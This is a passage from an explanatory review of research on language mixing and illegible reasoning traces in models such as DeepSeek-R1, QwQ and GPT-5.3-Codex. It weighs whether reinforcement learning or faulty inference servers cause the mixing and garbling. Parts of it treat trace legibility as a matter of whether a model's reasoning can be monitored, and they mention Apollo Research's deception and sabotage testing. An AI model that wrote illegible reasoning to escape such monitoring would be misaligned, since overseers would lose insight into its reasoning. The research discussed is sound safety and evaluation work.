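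| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| V3-Base after fine-tuning on the filtered samples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

After the cold start, the model was much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cold-start examples. Fine-tuning on the filtered samples, which contained no mixed-language traces, brought the AIME score up to R1-Zero's level, so language mixing can't be essential for solving AIME problems.

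R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and GPQA Diamond, though it scored much higher on programming. We can't infer from these scores how making R1 readable affected its performance, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. R1-Zero had far more reinforcement learning, for which DeepSeek used about 101,000 hours of GPU time, compared with 41,000 for R1. R1-Zero could also write up to 65,536 tokens per answer for its last 2,200 training steps, and its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit. The limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning was half that.

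### Did language mixing help R1?

*DeepSeek-R1* reported that the language reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", according to ablation experiments, which remove one component of a system to find out what it contributes. The common claim that DeepSeek showed language mixing to be useful to R1 goes back to this sentence. The January version gave no data and did not name the model, so readers could easily assume that it was R1.

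According to the later supplement, DeepSeek ran the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that has about a hundredth of R1's parameters and started out as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, once with the language reward and once without. The share of words in the target language gradually declined without the reward and held steady with it. AIME accuracy was comparable in the two runs, but the LiveCodeBench score was slightly lower with the reward.

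These results are better evidence about what causes language mixing than about whether it helps. The distilled model learned from traces that DeepSeek had already filtered to remove mixed languages, yet it still began to mix them more once training rewarded it mainly for right answers. So reinforcement learning on outcomes probably makes language mixing worse, at least in this model. The change was modest, however. DeepSeek plotted language consistency on a scale from 0.86 to 1.00, which implies that at least 86% of the words stayed in the target language even without the language-consistency reward.

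The evidence that mixing improved the answers is much weaker. The experiment didn't include R1, and a small model that learned to reason by imitation may not respond to the reward as R1 would. DeepSeek plotted one curve for each condition and didn't quantify the loss in programming. Two runs of the same reinforcement learning setup can end at slightly different scores, so a slight gap between single runs could be due to chance. There was hardly any gap in mathematics, where one would expect a better way of reasoning to show up.

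Even a real loss on LiveCodeBench would not show that switching languages had helped. The language reward gives the model a second goal, and pursuing it can lower accuracy whether or not mixing languages is useful. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, for example, the model learns only to write in more consistent English. The reward might also hurt programming in particular, because a trace about a Chinese coding question naturally contains English keywords and variable names. If the program counts these as foreign words, the reward discourages the model from discussing the code.

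DeepSeek could have tested the claim properly by training R1 several times with the reward and several times without it. A test that needs less compute is to stop a finished model from switching languages and see whether its answers get worse.

### A first-person style, made for users

According to the supplement, DeepSeek's motivation for the cold start was "primarily product-driven", because users find responses more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning resembles a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether. DeepSeek had the cold-start traces written in the first person, and R1 uses "I" more often.

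R1's later output resembles its training examples, from which it learned its chatty opening. A mathematics example that DeepSeek published begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", and R1's trace on the chemistry question in Jose's article begins "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out".

For some general tasks, DeepSeek had a model write a trace before answering. It asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no markdown, and wanted the trace to begin with who the user is, their situation and what they need, including needs they have not stated. Human annotators then checked the results for accuracy. In one example, the user wants a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along", and the trace starts with "Okay, I need to help the user". When R1 expresses concern for a user in this way, it is at least partly reproducing a pattern that DeepSeek asked for, which makes it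 harder to infer R1's motives from the trace.

DeepSeek itself warned that users may trust such traces more than they should. It wrote that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and doesn't show that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence. The warning is consistent with a Scientific American report that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to peer reviewers.

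DeepSeek's editing doesn't account for all of the humanlike text. R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." without any cold-start examples, and "wait" became much more frequent late in its training. So hesitation and self-correction could develop through reinforcement learning alone, while the first-person voice and the attention to users' unstated needs owe much more to the editing.

DeepSeek was also unsure whether the rewriting had lost anything. It wrote that raw R1-Zero reasoning "may possess potential that extends beyond the limitations of current human priors", meaning people's existing ideas of what good reasoning looks like. It had left R1-Zero's wording free for a similar reason. Yet in the January version, DeepSeek reported that using human priors to design the cold-start data had led to better performance than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek could have compared raw R1-Zero traces with their rewritten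 versions directly by fine-tuning a copy of V3-Base on each, then giving both copies the same reinforcement learning.

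## Switching between languages

DeepSeek did not publish how often R1-Zero or R1 switched languages, and its evidence that discouraging switching reduced accuracy came from a small distilled model. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted switches between Chinese and English in ten models, including R1-Zero and R1. They also prevented one model from switching to see whether its answers got worse.

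### How often the models switch

Li and colleagues tested each model on MATH500, a set of 500 high-school and early undergraduate math problems, once in English and once in Chinese. GPT-4o translated the problems, and the researchers corrected the translations by hand.

To find switches, a program first removes mathematical notation (formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters). It then divides the remaining text into runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters, and counts a switch wherever one kind follows the other. It ignores single letters, function names such as "sin" and "ln", and labels such as "ab" and "ABCD", because Chinese mathematical writing uses these too.

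The program's mistakes mostly affect Chinese answers. When it fails to recognize a piece of notation in a Chinese answer, it counts a switch to English, but the same mistake in an English answer has no effect. It also counts a switch when an otherwise Chinese solution ends with an English heading such as "Final Answer". The rates for Chinese prompts are therefore probably a little too high compared with those for English prompts.

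| Model | Main training after text prediction | Chinese prompts: answers with a switch | Chinese prompts: switches per answer | Chinese prompts: tokens not in Chinese | English prompts: answers with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0.0% |
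| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |
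| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation of R1 | 23.6% | 2.46 | 0.31% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1 | 21.2% | 1.94 | 0.24% | 0.0% |

On English prompts, neither R1-Zero nor R1 switched languages once in 500 answers. A model that switched in one answer out of 170 would have only about a 5% chance of showing no switches in 500 answers, so the true rate on problems like these, at these settings, was probably below 0.6%.

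Almost all the switching in the table is English appearing in Chinese reasoning, and the English usually makes up very little of the text. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in more than three-quarters of its answers to Chinese prompts, but 96% of its tokens were still in Chinese.

The share of answers with a switch also depends on answer length, because longer answers have more chances to contain one. Li and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by prompting the models that had no reasoning training to reason at length, but this worked only partly. In a check on the Chinese problems, answers averaged about 670 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and about 3,420 for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B was more than three times as likely to switch somewhere in an answer, but its share of tokens in the other language was only about twice as high.

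### Why R1-Zero switched less than R1

These counts appear to show the opposite of what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek complained about language mixing in R1-Zero and trained R1 to avoid it, yet R1 switched languages in 27.1% of its answers to Chinese prompts, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero.

0.82% of R1-Zero's tokens were not in Chinese, about twice R1's 0.38%. In answers with any switches, R1-Zero averaged about two and R1 about 16, calculated by dividing the average number of switches per answer by the share of answers that contained any. So R1-Zero seldom left Chinese but wrote longer passages in another language when it did, while R1 inserted short bits of English into its answers. Someone who reads only Chinese would probably have missed more of R1-Zero's reasoning than of R1's.

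Li and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that greedy decoding may explain the low rate for R1-Zero. If R1-Zero gave a switch a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each of 2,000 points in an answer, sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce at least one switch in about 18% of answers, and greedy decoding would produce none. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's outputs at a temperature of 1 during training, so it would have seen switches that greedy decoding hides. Greedy decoding could also raise the average number of switches, because it can cause the repetition that DeepSeek warned of, and an answer could repeat the same English phrase many times.

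But the same test used greedy decoding for R1 too, so greedy decoding can explain the gap only if it suppressed R1-Zero's switches much more than R1's. That would happen if R1 mostly switched when an English word was the most likely next token, while R1-Zero mostly switched by sampling unlikely tokens. R1's many short insertions fit this explanation. Running both models several times at temperatures of 0.6 and 1 would show whether it's right. It would also help to use a fixed provider, since Li and colleagues reached the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various inference providers.

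### What the switches look like

Li and colleagues read answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched most, and describe four patterns.

| Pattern | Example | In English |
|---|---|---|
| A single word or phrase | 因为除法会 undefined | "because the division becomes undefined" |
| A technical term | 我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法 | "I remember there's a method called polynomial long division" |
| A stock phrase or heading | wait a minute, 我需要确认一下这个结论 | "wait a minute, I need to double-check this conclusion" |
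| A complete change of language when stuck | 或者, perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4 | "or, perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4" |

Short switches for a word or phrase were the most common. Li and colleagues think English is sometimes more precise or takes fewer tokens. For example, one Chinese word for "undefined", 无意义, can also mean "meaningless", and another, 未定义, can suggest "not yet defined". "Undefined" is one token for this model, while each of the Chinese words is two. A few English sentences also contained Chinese words, as in "the ratio of 相似 triangles", where 相似 means "similar".

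The switch to English for technical terms has a simpler explanation. "Cauchy" and "polynomial long division" appear far more often in English in the model's training data. People who study mathematics in a second language mix languages in much the same way when they talk.

The stock phrases seem unlikely to help. The model may have picked up "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" from English examples during fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues suggest, and kept using them whatever the language of the problem. A Chinese solution with an English heading counts as an answer with a switch, so this habit could account for an unknown part of the 77.4%.

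Complete switches of language usually happened when the model was struggling with a problem. In one trace, it writes in Chinese that it may have misread the problem, then writes 或者 ("or") and continues in English with "perhaps". Li and colleagues suggest that the switch may work like a fresh start, but report that the model often still failed to solve these problems.

Longer answers contained slightly more switches per token and a larger share of the other language, and harder problems led to longer answers. Li and colleagues interpret the extra switching as a strategy for difficult problems. It could equally be a symptom of difficulty, because a model that is stuck may spread its probability over many possible next words in both languages. Wang and colleagues studied language mixing across 15 languages and also found more of it on harder problems. Their result extends the pattern well beyond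 Chinese and English but fits both explanations.

### Whether training rewards switching

Li and colleagues conclude that models mix languages as a "deliberate strategy". They argue that training on outcomes makes models switch languages more because answers with switches are more often right. Preventing a model from switching makes it less accurate, and helping it pick better moments to switch makes it more accurate.

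Part of the evidence that training affects language switching comes from comparing models. As a group, models trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes switched most on Chinese prompts, followed by models trained only to predict text, and then assistants. The low rates for assistants make sense, since the examples people write and prefer are in one language.

R1-Zero is the weak point in Li and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning, though it should be the best test because DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning to train it. It switched languages in fewer answers than either of the two base models and in only slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues reasonably leave DeepSeek-V3-Base out of their interpretation because it often rambled and failed to stop, but this removes the model R1-Zero was trained from from the comparison. The two QwQ models also differ from each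 other by far more than R1 differs from the base models, and Li and colleagues suspect that Alibaba added a language constraint to the later one. They call their claim preliminary because the models also went through other kinds of training.

Li and colleagues followed a single model, Tina-Open-RS1, through training. Its developers made it by using GRPO to further train DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues had each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, answer held-out English problems from MATH500.

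| Training step | Responses with a switch | Average score with a switch | Average score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | No such responses |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | No such responses |

Up to step 800, responses with a switch scored between 0.14 and 0.26 higher than those without one. GRPO would therefore have reinforced the foreign words in these responses along with the rest of the text. This is the clearest evidence that outcome training can increase language mixing without anyone intending it. It also fits DeepSeek's own experiment, in which a distilled model gradually used the target language less when it wasn't rewarded for using it.

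The switches may not have caused the higher scores, because GRPO would reinforce them just as much if they happened to appear in responses that succeeded for other reasons. By step 1,200, responses with switches were scoring slightly lower than the rest, yet the share of responses with a switch kept rising to 100%. Something other than a continuing scoring advantage must have driven that last part of the rise, possibly random drift.

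The samples also look small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint. If so, the score of 0.611 at step 1,200 is an average over nine responses. It is also odd that a quarter of the small model's responses to English problems contained a switch before any of this training, when two larger distilled models had none in 500 answers each. Li and colleagues presumably sampled several responses per problem here, to compare them within groups, instead of using greedy decoding, which may explain some of the difference. A model this small may also switch languages more often.

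### A contrary result from logic puzzles

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, reached the opposite conclusion about the scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to use the islanders' statements to work out who was a knight and who was a knave. All the puzzles were in English, but Chinese words appeared in the reasoning and became more frequent over the first 1,800 training steps.

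Xie and colleagues then compared the rewards of responses with and without particular words. Responses containing certain words from other languages generally scored lower. The researchers concluded that mixing languages significantly reduces reasoning ability and recommended penalizing it.

This is a correlation, and other results from the same analysis show that it is weak evidence of cause. Responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average and those containing "reevaluate" scored lower, but the hyphen can't have caused the difference. The researchers noted that "reevaluate" was rare, so its score came from very few responses. They also found low scores for responses containing "recheck" and suggested that the model writes it when it is unsure of its answer. Chinese words could have low scores for the same reason, especially as QwQ-32B-Preview tended to change language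 when it was stuck.

Comparing responses to different puzzles can also mislead if the model uses Chinese more often on hard ones. For example, Chinese might appear in 10% of responses to an easy set of puzzles, where the model is right 95% of the time, and in 50% of responses to an equally large hard set, where it is right 60% of the time. Even if using Chinese had no effect on accuracy for any puzzle, responses containing it would be right only 66% of the time, against 83% for the rest. Li and colleagues largely avoided this by comparing responses to the same problem, so their result is the more informative of the two, despite the small samples.

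This kind of explanation would also resolve a puzzle in the *Logic-RL* results. If Chinese words really lowered the reward, training should have made them rarer, but they became more common. Xie and colleagues offer a different hypothesis: some Chinese tokens might produce hidden states (the intermediate results inside the network) that happen to be "favorable" under their reward. They left this for future work.

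### Taking English away

Correlations can't settle the question, so Li and colleagues intervened. They used constrained decoding on QwQ-32B-Preview, which means that they blocked every token of one language at each step. The program sets the probability of a blocked token to zero and scales up the others:

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in \text{allowed}} p(s)}$$

In an invented example where each word is a single token, the model gives "undefined" a probability of 0.80, 无意义 0.12, and other Chinese continuations 0.08 in total. With English blocked, the probability of 无意义 rises to 0.60 and greedy decoding picks it. The sentence then continues from a word that was much less probable than "undefined" before the block.

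Forcing the model to write only Chinese on the Chinese version of MATH500 lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91% to 85%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500 (p = 0.0017). If this was an ordinary two-sided test on one answer per problem, the p-value implies that about 80 results changed, roughly 54 from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. So even in the experiment most favorable to switching, writing only Chinese probably helped on about a third of the problems where it changed the result.

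The corresponding test of removing Chinese from answers to English prompts could show very little, because the model switched languages in only 0.6% of them. The 5.6 points measure how much English words help a model reasoning in Chinese on problems originally written in English. They don't support the popular idea that models switch to Chinese because it is more efficient for thinking.

The effect reversed on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. QwQ-32B-Preview answered more of them correctly in Chinese than in English, and forcing it to write only Chinese improved its accuracy further. Li and colleagues explain that the model probably saw such questions mainly in Chinese during training but still habitually switched to English. This explanation also fits the earlier result, in which English helped with problems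 from an English source.

### Does blocking tokens do harm in itself?

An accuracy loss under constrained decoding could come from the constraint and have little to do with language. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation. A trained model has learned to continue from text like its own, and repeatedly blocking its most likely next token makes it continue from text it would rarely have produced. If QwQ-32B-Preview normally starts checking its work with the English words "wait a minute", blocking those words might make it skip the check.

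The program also has to classify each token as English or not, and variable names and formatting commands often use Latin letters too. Li and colleagues have it treat everything between brackets as mathematics. If it blocks a variable name or formatting command elsewhere, it may disrupt the model's reasoning in a way unrelated to Chinese or English.

The same kind of blocking raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, so it doesn't always lower accuracy by several points. It may still have done some damage there, which the benefit of staying in Chinese could have outweighed. A better control would block an equally likely set of Chinese words, forcing the model to use Chinese synonyms, and measure how much accuracy falls. If blocking English lowered accuracy by more than that, the extra loss would be due to the loss of English.

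The experiment also doesn't establish that mixing languages is a good way to reason, because taking English away from a finished model shows only what that model depends on. A model that learned from the start to reason only in Chinese might know better ways to say "undefined" in Chinese and not need the English word. R1's development points in this direction, because fine-tuning V3-Base on traces without mixed languages was enough to match R1-Zero's score on the AIME competition.

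### Choosing when to switch

Li and colleagues also tried to improve on QwQ-32B-Preview's own choices of when to switch languages. They took points where the model switched, or where it gave both languages a reasonable probability, and generated two complete answers from each, one with the switch and one without. They labeled the switch helpful if only the answer with it was right, harmful if only the answer without it was right, and neutral if both were right or both were wrong.

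| Problems | Helpful | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,260 (10.5%) | 9,623 (80.3%) | 1,103 (9.2%) |
| Gaokao Cloze | 382 (14.3%) | 2,020 (75.7%) | 268 (10.0%) |

These counts, which appear in an appendix, may be the paper's most useful result. About four in five switches made no difference to whether the answer was right, and on MATH500 the helpful ones barely outnumbered the harmful ones. Any change of wording can alter a long derivation and make its final answer right or wrong, so replacing a Chinese word with a Chinese synonym might well produce a similar split. The effects of single switches also don't simply add up. On Gaokao Cloze, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by 382 to 268, yet blocking all switches improved accuracy.

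The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's hidden states at a possible switch and predicts whether switching will help. During generation, the probe could block switches it predicted would be harmful and force ones it predicted would be helpful. On test problems not used to train the probe, accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random divisions of the problems.

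The larger gain, on Gaokao Cloze, is less convincing. Each test used a fifth of the dataset, about 24 problems, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one additional right answer per test. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions, adding a point when it blocked a harmful switch or forced a helpful one and subtracting a point for the opposite mistakes. On Gaokao Cloze the average score was 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040 across the five tests, so the probe did no better than chance. A probe trained on MATH500 scored below zero on Gaokao Cloze, yet accuracy still rose by 2.12 points. If the probe's decisions didn't help on average, they probably contributed little to the gains.

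The evidence from MATH500 is somewhat better. The average decision score was 0.0056, with a standard deviation of 0.0029, and the accuracy gain was 1.62 points, with a standard deviation of 1.01. Each test had about 100 problems, so the gain amounts to one or two more correct answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the gain ranged from zero to 3.33 points, or one problem.

Some of the explanations for individual switches also seem strained. In one trace, the probe changed the Chinese word for "elegant" into English. Li and colleagues suggest that calling one's own solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese, but it's hard to see why modesty would matter when solving a trigonometry problem. The probe results are consistent with a small benefit from well-chosen switches, but they add little evidence beyond the blocking experiment.

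### Switching or just a better language

The results on MATH500 and Gaokao Cloze suggest that a model does better when it can use its strongest language for the problem. This differs from the claim that alternating between languages helps. If the benefit comes from the language, a model should gain at least as much by using that language throughout.

Wang and colleagues' experiments support the simpler explanation. They used constrained decoding to restrict a model's reasoning to one script, and found large gains on Hindi prompts when that script was Latin. The model couldn't use Hindi's own script, so the improvement can't have come from switching between the two. The result also shows that blocking tokens can raise accuracy, which weakens the objection that constrained decoding harms models in general.

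They also compared the scripts in the traces with those in the models' internal representations and found that the proportions closely matched. A mixture of scripts in a trace thus seems to reflect the languages that are already most common in the network's internal representations. On this view, the model switches to one of those languages when nothing keeps it in the prompt's language, and the switch need not be strategic. But the match is only a correlation and doesn't show that the network computes "in" any language.

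Wang and colleagues reported that distilled models mixed languages more than the models they started from. On MATH500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B switched languages in 21.2% of its Chinese answers, compared with 14.8% for Qwen2.5-32B, the model it started from. But the distilled model had a much smaller share of its tokens outside Chinese, 0.24% compared with 1.42%. It had learned from R1's filtered traces, and like R1 it switched often but briefly.

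For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models, using prompts in 18 languages. English prompts rarely led to any mixing, so the researchers left them out of most measurements. For most other prompt languages, the mixed traces were mainly in English. Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese, even though none of the three languages is related to Chinese or shares its script.

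Models often switched languages to translate the question into a language with more training data, or to quote the question's original wording while reasoning in another language. Quoting is harmless to readers and easy to explain, but it inflates counts of language mixing, because each Arabic phrase repeated from the prompt in a fluent English trace adds two switches.

In a larger analysis, Lin and Jurgens examined how features of language-mixed reasoning related to correct answers in 80,532 responses from three models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and 120 fine-tuned versions of those models. The prompts were in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, and the statistical model accounted for differences between models and between languages.

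Reasoning mainly in English was associated with better results than reasoning mainly in the prompt's language. The coefficient was 0.43 in log-odds, which would raise a 60% chance of a right answer to about 70%. Using the correct foreign word for the meaning was also associated with right answers (0.18), as was a more even balance of languages (0.18), while frequent switching was associated with wrong ones (−0.10). The result for even balance is some evidence that mixing itself helps, since it isn't obvious why a half-English trace should do better than one with only a little English or a little Hindi. But if alternating between languages were the source of the benefit, frequent switching should have been associated with right answers too. In the smaller set of 7,000 traces, frequent switching had no significant effect.

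These are correlations too, and a language model rated whether the foreign words were correct. The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper come closer to testing causes. Lin and Jurgens trained models on several kinds of examples, including traces that mixed languages and plain translation exercises without any reasoning. Training on the mixed traces hardly changed how the models switched languages. Training on translation made their switches more accurate and less frequent, and raised accuracy in the languages with the least training data by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 3.11).

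### Mixing in a later model

Language mixing continued after R1. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, examined a nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script.

| Model | Reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script | Number in a trace of 10,000 tokens |
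|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | About 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

This is more than 30 times the share in GPT-5. It is also much higher than R1's rate on English problems in MATH500, which was zero, but the two tests have little in common. Apollo sampled a different model under different conditions, and its tests included short machine-learning engineering tasks and questions on subjects such as biology and chemistry. Apollo also counted scripts rather than languages, so a French or Spanish word would not add to its figure.

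Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones in otherwise English reasoning. This matches the most common pattern in QwQ-32B-Preview, though the surrounding text there was not English. The foreign words were also more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. Similarly, QwQ-32B-Preview switched from Chinese to English halfway through a problem it could not solve. OpenAI does not explain the increase or report whether the model's answers got worse without the foreign words.

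## Garbled text in R1: the model or the server?

Most of the evidence that R1 writes garbled text, as opposed to mixing languages, came from one study, which Arun Jose published in October 2025. In April 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 part of the experiment with a different inference provider, and the garbled text disappeared.

### Jose's study of 14 models

For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond without the multiple-choice options. This made the questions harder because the models couldn't answer by elimination, so their accuracy isn't comparable with published scores on the benchmark, such as the 71.5% DeepSeek reported for R1.

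Ten of the 14 were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and six of Anthropic's Claude models. Jose classed the other four as non-reasoning models: DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1, although the distilled models had learned to imitate R1's reasoning. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, and V3 almost never did.

R1's average illegibility score was 4.30, R1-Zero's was 4.59 and QwQ's was 3.78. Jose considers text above 5 hard to monitor. Legibility varied a lot, and Jose estimates that about half of the traces from R1 and QwQ were fairly legible. In one of the illegible passages, R1 describes a reaction as "elimination of HBr sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6". Removing HBr from the starting material does give benzyne, but "guilty ethan" has nothing to do with the reaction.

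The traces usually started out clear and became less legible toward the end, and they were less legible on harder questions. The final answer was always legible, even when the text just before it was not.

Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause, mainly because V3 stayed legible. He suggested that training strongly favors normal text at the start of a trace, but that the model moves further from familiar text the longer it writes.

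V3 is a weaker comparison than it seems. Jose describes it as the base model for R1 and R1-Zero, but it is the assistant version, and its extra training may explain why its text is legible.

The models also ran on different companies' servers. All four reasoning models that wrote illegible text have open weights, so any inference provider can run them, and Jose accessed them through OpenRouter. Claude models run only on Anthropic's service and those of its cloud partners. V3 also has open weights and stayed legible, so outside hosting can't be the whole explanation, but V3 doesn't write long reasoning traces and so has fewer chances to produce illegible text.

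### How a server can garble a model's output

nostalgebraist doubted the R1 results before rerunning anything. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* quotes an earlier comment in which nostalgebraist wrote that R1's traces on GPQA are typically long but fluent all the way through. According to the comment, it is very easy to set up a server for R1 incorrectly, and the model then lapses into nonsense from time to time, in its answers as well as its reasoning. nostalgebraist offered to bet that the garble would vary between providers and be largely or entirely absent from DeepSeek's own service.

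A server can make a mistake when it computes the probabilities for the next token or when it samples a token from them. Either mistake can put a nonsense word into the text, even if the weights are exactly those the developer released.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes both kinds of mistake on its own servers. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

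Another fault affected the choice of token. Anthropic's servers choose only among the most likely tokens, typically those whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%. But some of the arithmetic used 16-bit numbers and some used 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes excluded from consideration. A shortcut for finding the top tokens also sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

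Losing the top token can have a large effect. Suppose it has a probability of 95% and some stray word has 0.1%. If the top token drops out, the remaining probabilities add up to only 5%, so the server scales them up twentyfold, and the stray word's chance of appearing rises to 2%.

There is no evidence that the server in Jose's study had either of these bugs. But the bugs show that a server alone can make a good model write foreign words and nonsense, and that the server's operators may not notice for a while. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

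Occasional serving errors could also produce most of the patterns Jose found. If a server inserted a bad token once in every 10,000 tokens on average, about 26% of 3,000-token traces would contain at least one, compared with 78% of 15,000-token traces. Harder questions lead to longer traces, so their traces would contain bad tokens more often. About 90% of 1,000-token replies from a model such as V3 would contain none. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, a trace may stay garbled after a bad token, which would put most of the garbled text near the end.

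A server fault is harder to square with the legible final answers. The answer comes after the trace, so a fault that got worse with length should have damaged it at least as badly. If the errors were only occasional, a short answer could avoid most of them, but R1 would still have to recover from the nonsense just before it. That is possible, because DeepSeek trained R1 to write a tidy summary after every trace. The server might produce the first few bad tokens, and R1 might then continue in the same style until it reached the marker that opens the answer. In that case, both the server and the model would have contributed to the garbled text. This is only a guess, and testing it would require inserting bad tokens into clean traces.

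Servers can also give different results without such obvious errors. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open models on five popular serving programs and a reference program, keeping the weights, hardware and decoding settings the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of a set of grade-school math problems on the reference program but 61.9% on Ollama. On GPQA Diamond, the model's outputs on Ollama were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average.

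Pape and colleagues attribute such differences to the programs' default settings and to small numerical discrepancies. Even a tiny discrepancy can change which token ranks highest, and one different token near the start can lead to a completely different trace. They measured accuracy and length rather than legibility, so their results don't show that these differences cause garbled text. But the results do make it risky to conclude that a behavior comes from the model after running it on a single server. They also analyzed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely report which serving software they used.

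### The same questions on another server

nostalgebraist used Jose's code, questions and judge model. Jose's files contained several R1 runs, and in the one that matched his published average, the model had written three traces for each of the first 100 GPQA Diamond questions. Its settings listed two inference providers, Targon and Nebius, but the logs showed that every request had gone to Targon.

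By then neither company offered R1 on OpenRouter, which left only Novita and Microsoft's Azure. nostalgebraist first let OpenRouter use both. Azure's responses often had no final answer, apparently because the model had run out of room while still reasoning. nostalgebraist then repeated the run using only Novita.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (the rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.305 | 2.280 |
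| Standard deviation | 2.135 | 0.755 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and the few that scored 5 contained dense chemistry or repetition, not garbled text. On Targon, 60 traces had scored 7 or more. That difference is too large to be chance, and nostalgebraist had predicted its direction.

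Jose's paper gives a higher share of very illegible traces, 29.4% instead of 20.3%, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce the published figure from any of the runs in Jose's files. Both figures are far above Novita's 0%.

nostalgebraist also repeated another of Jose's runs, which covered all the GPQA Diamond questions with one trace each and didn't specify a provider. On Novita, the results were broadly similar to those in the table. The clean traces were therefore not peculiar to the first 100 questions.

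### Why accuracy matters

The difference in legibility doesn't show which provider was serving R1 badly. Jose replied to the original comment that, as he remembered it, some providers' R1 did write legible traces, but those providers were marked as serving a quantized version. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which can make the model worse. If quantization had altered R1 on those servers, the garbled traces might be what the real R1 writes, and the legible ones a side effect of that change.

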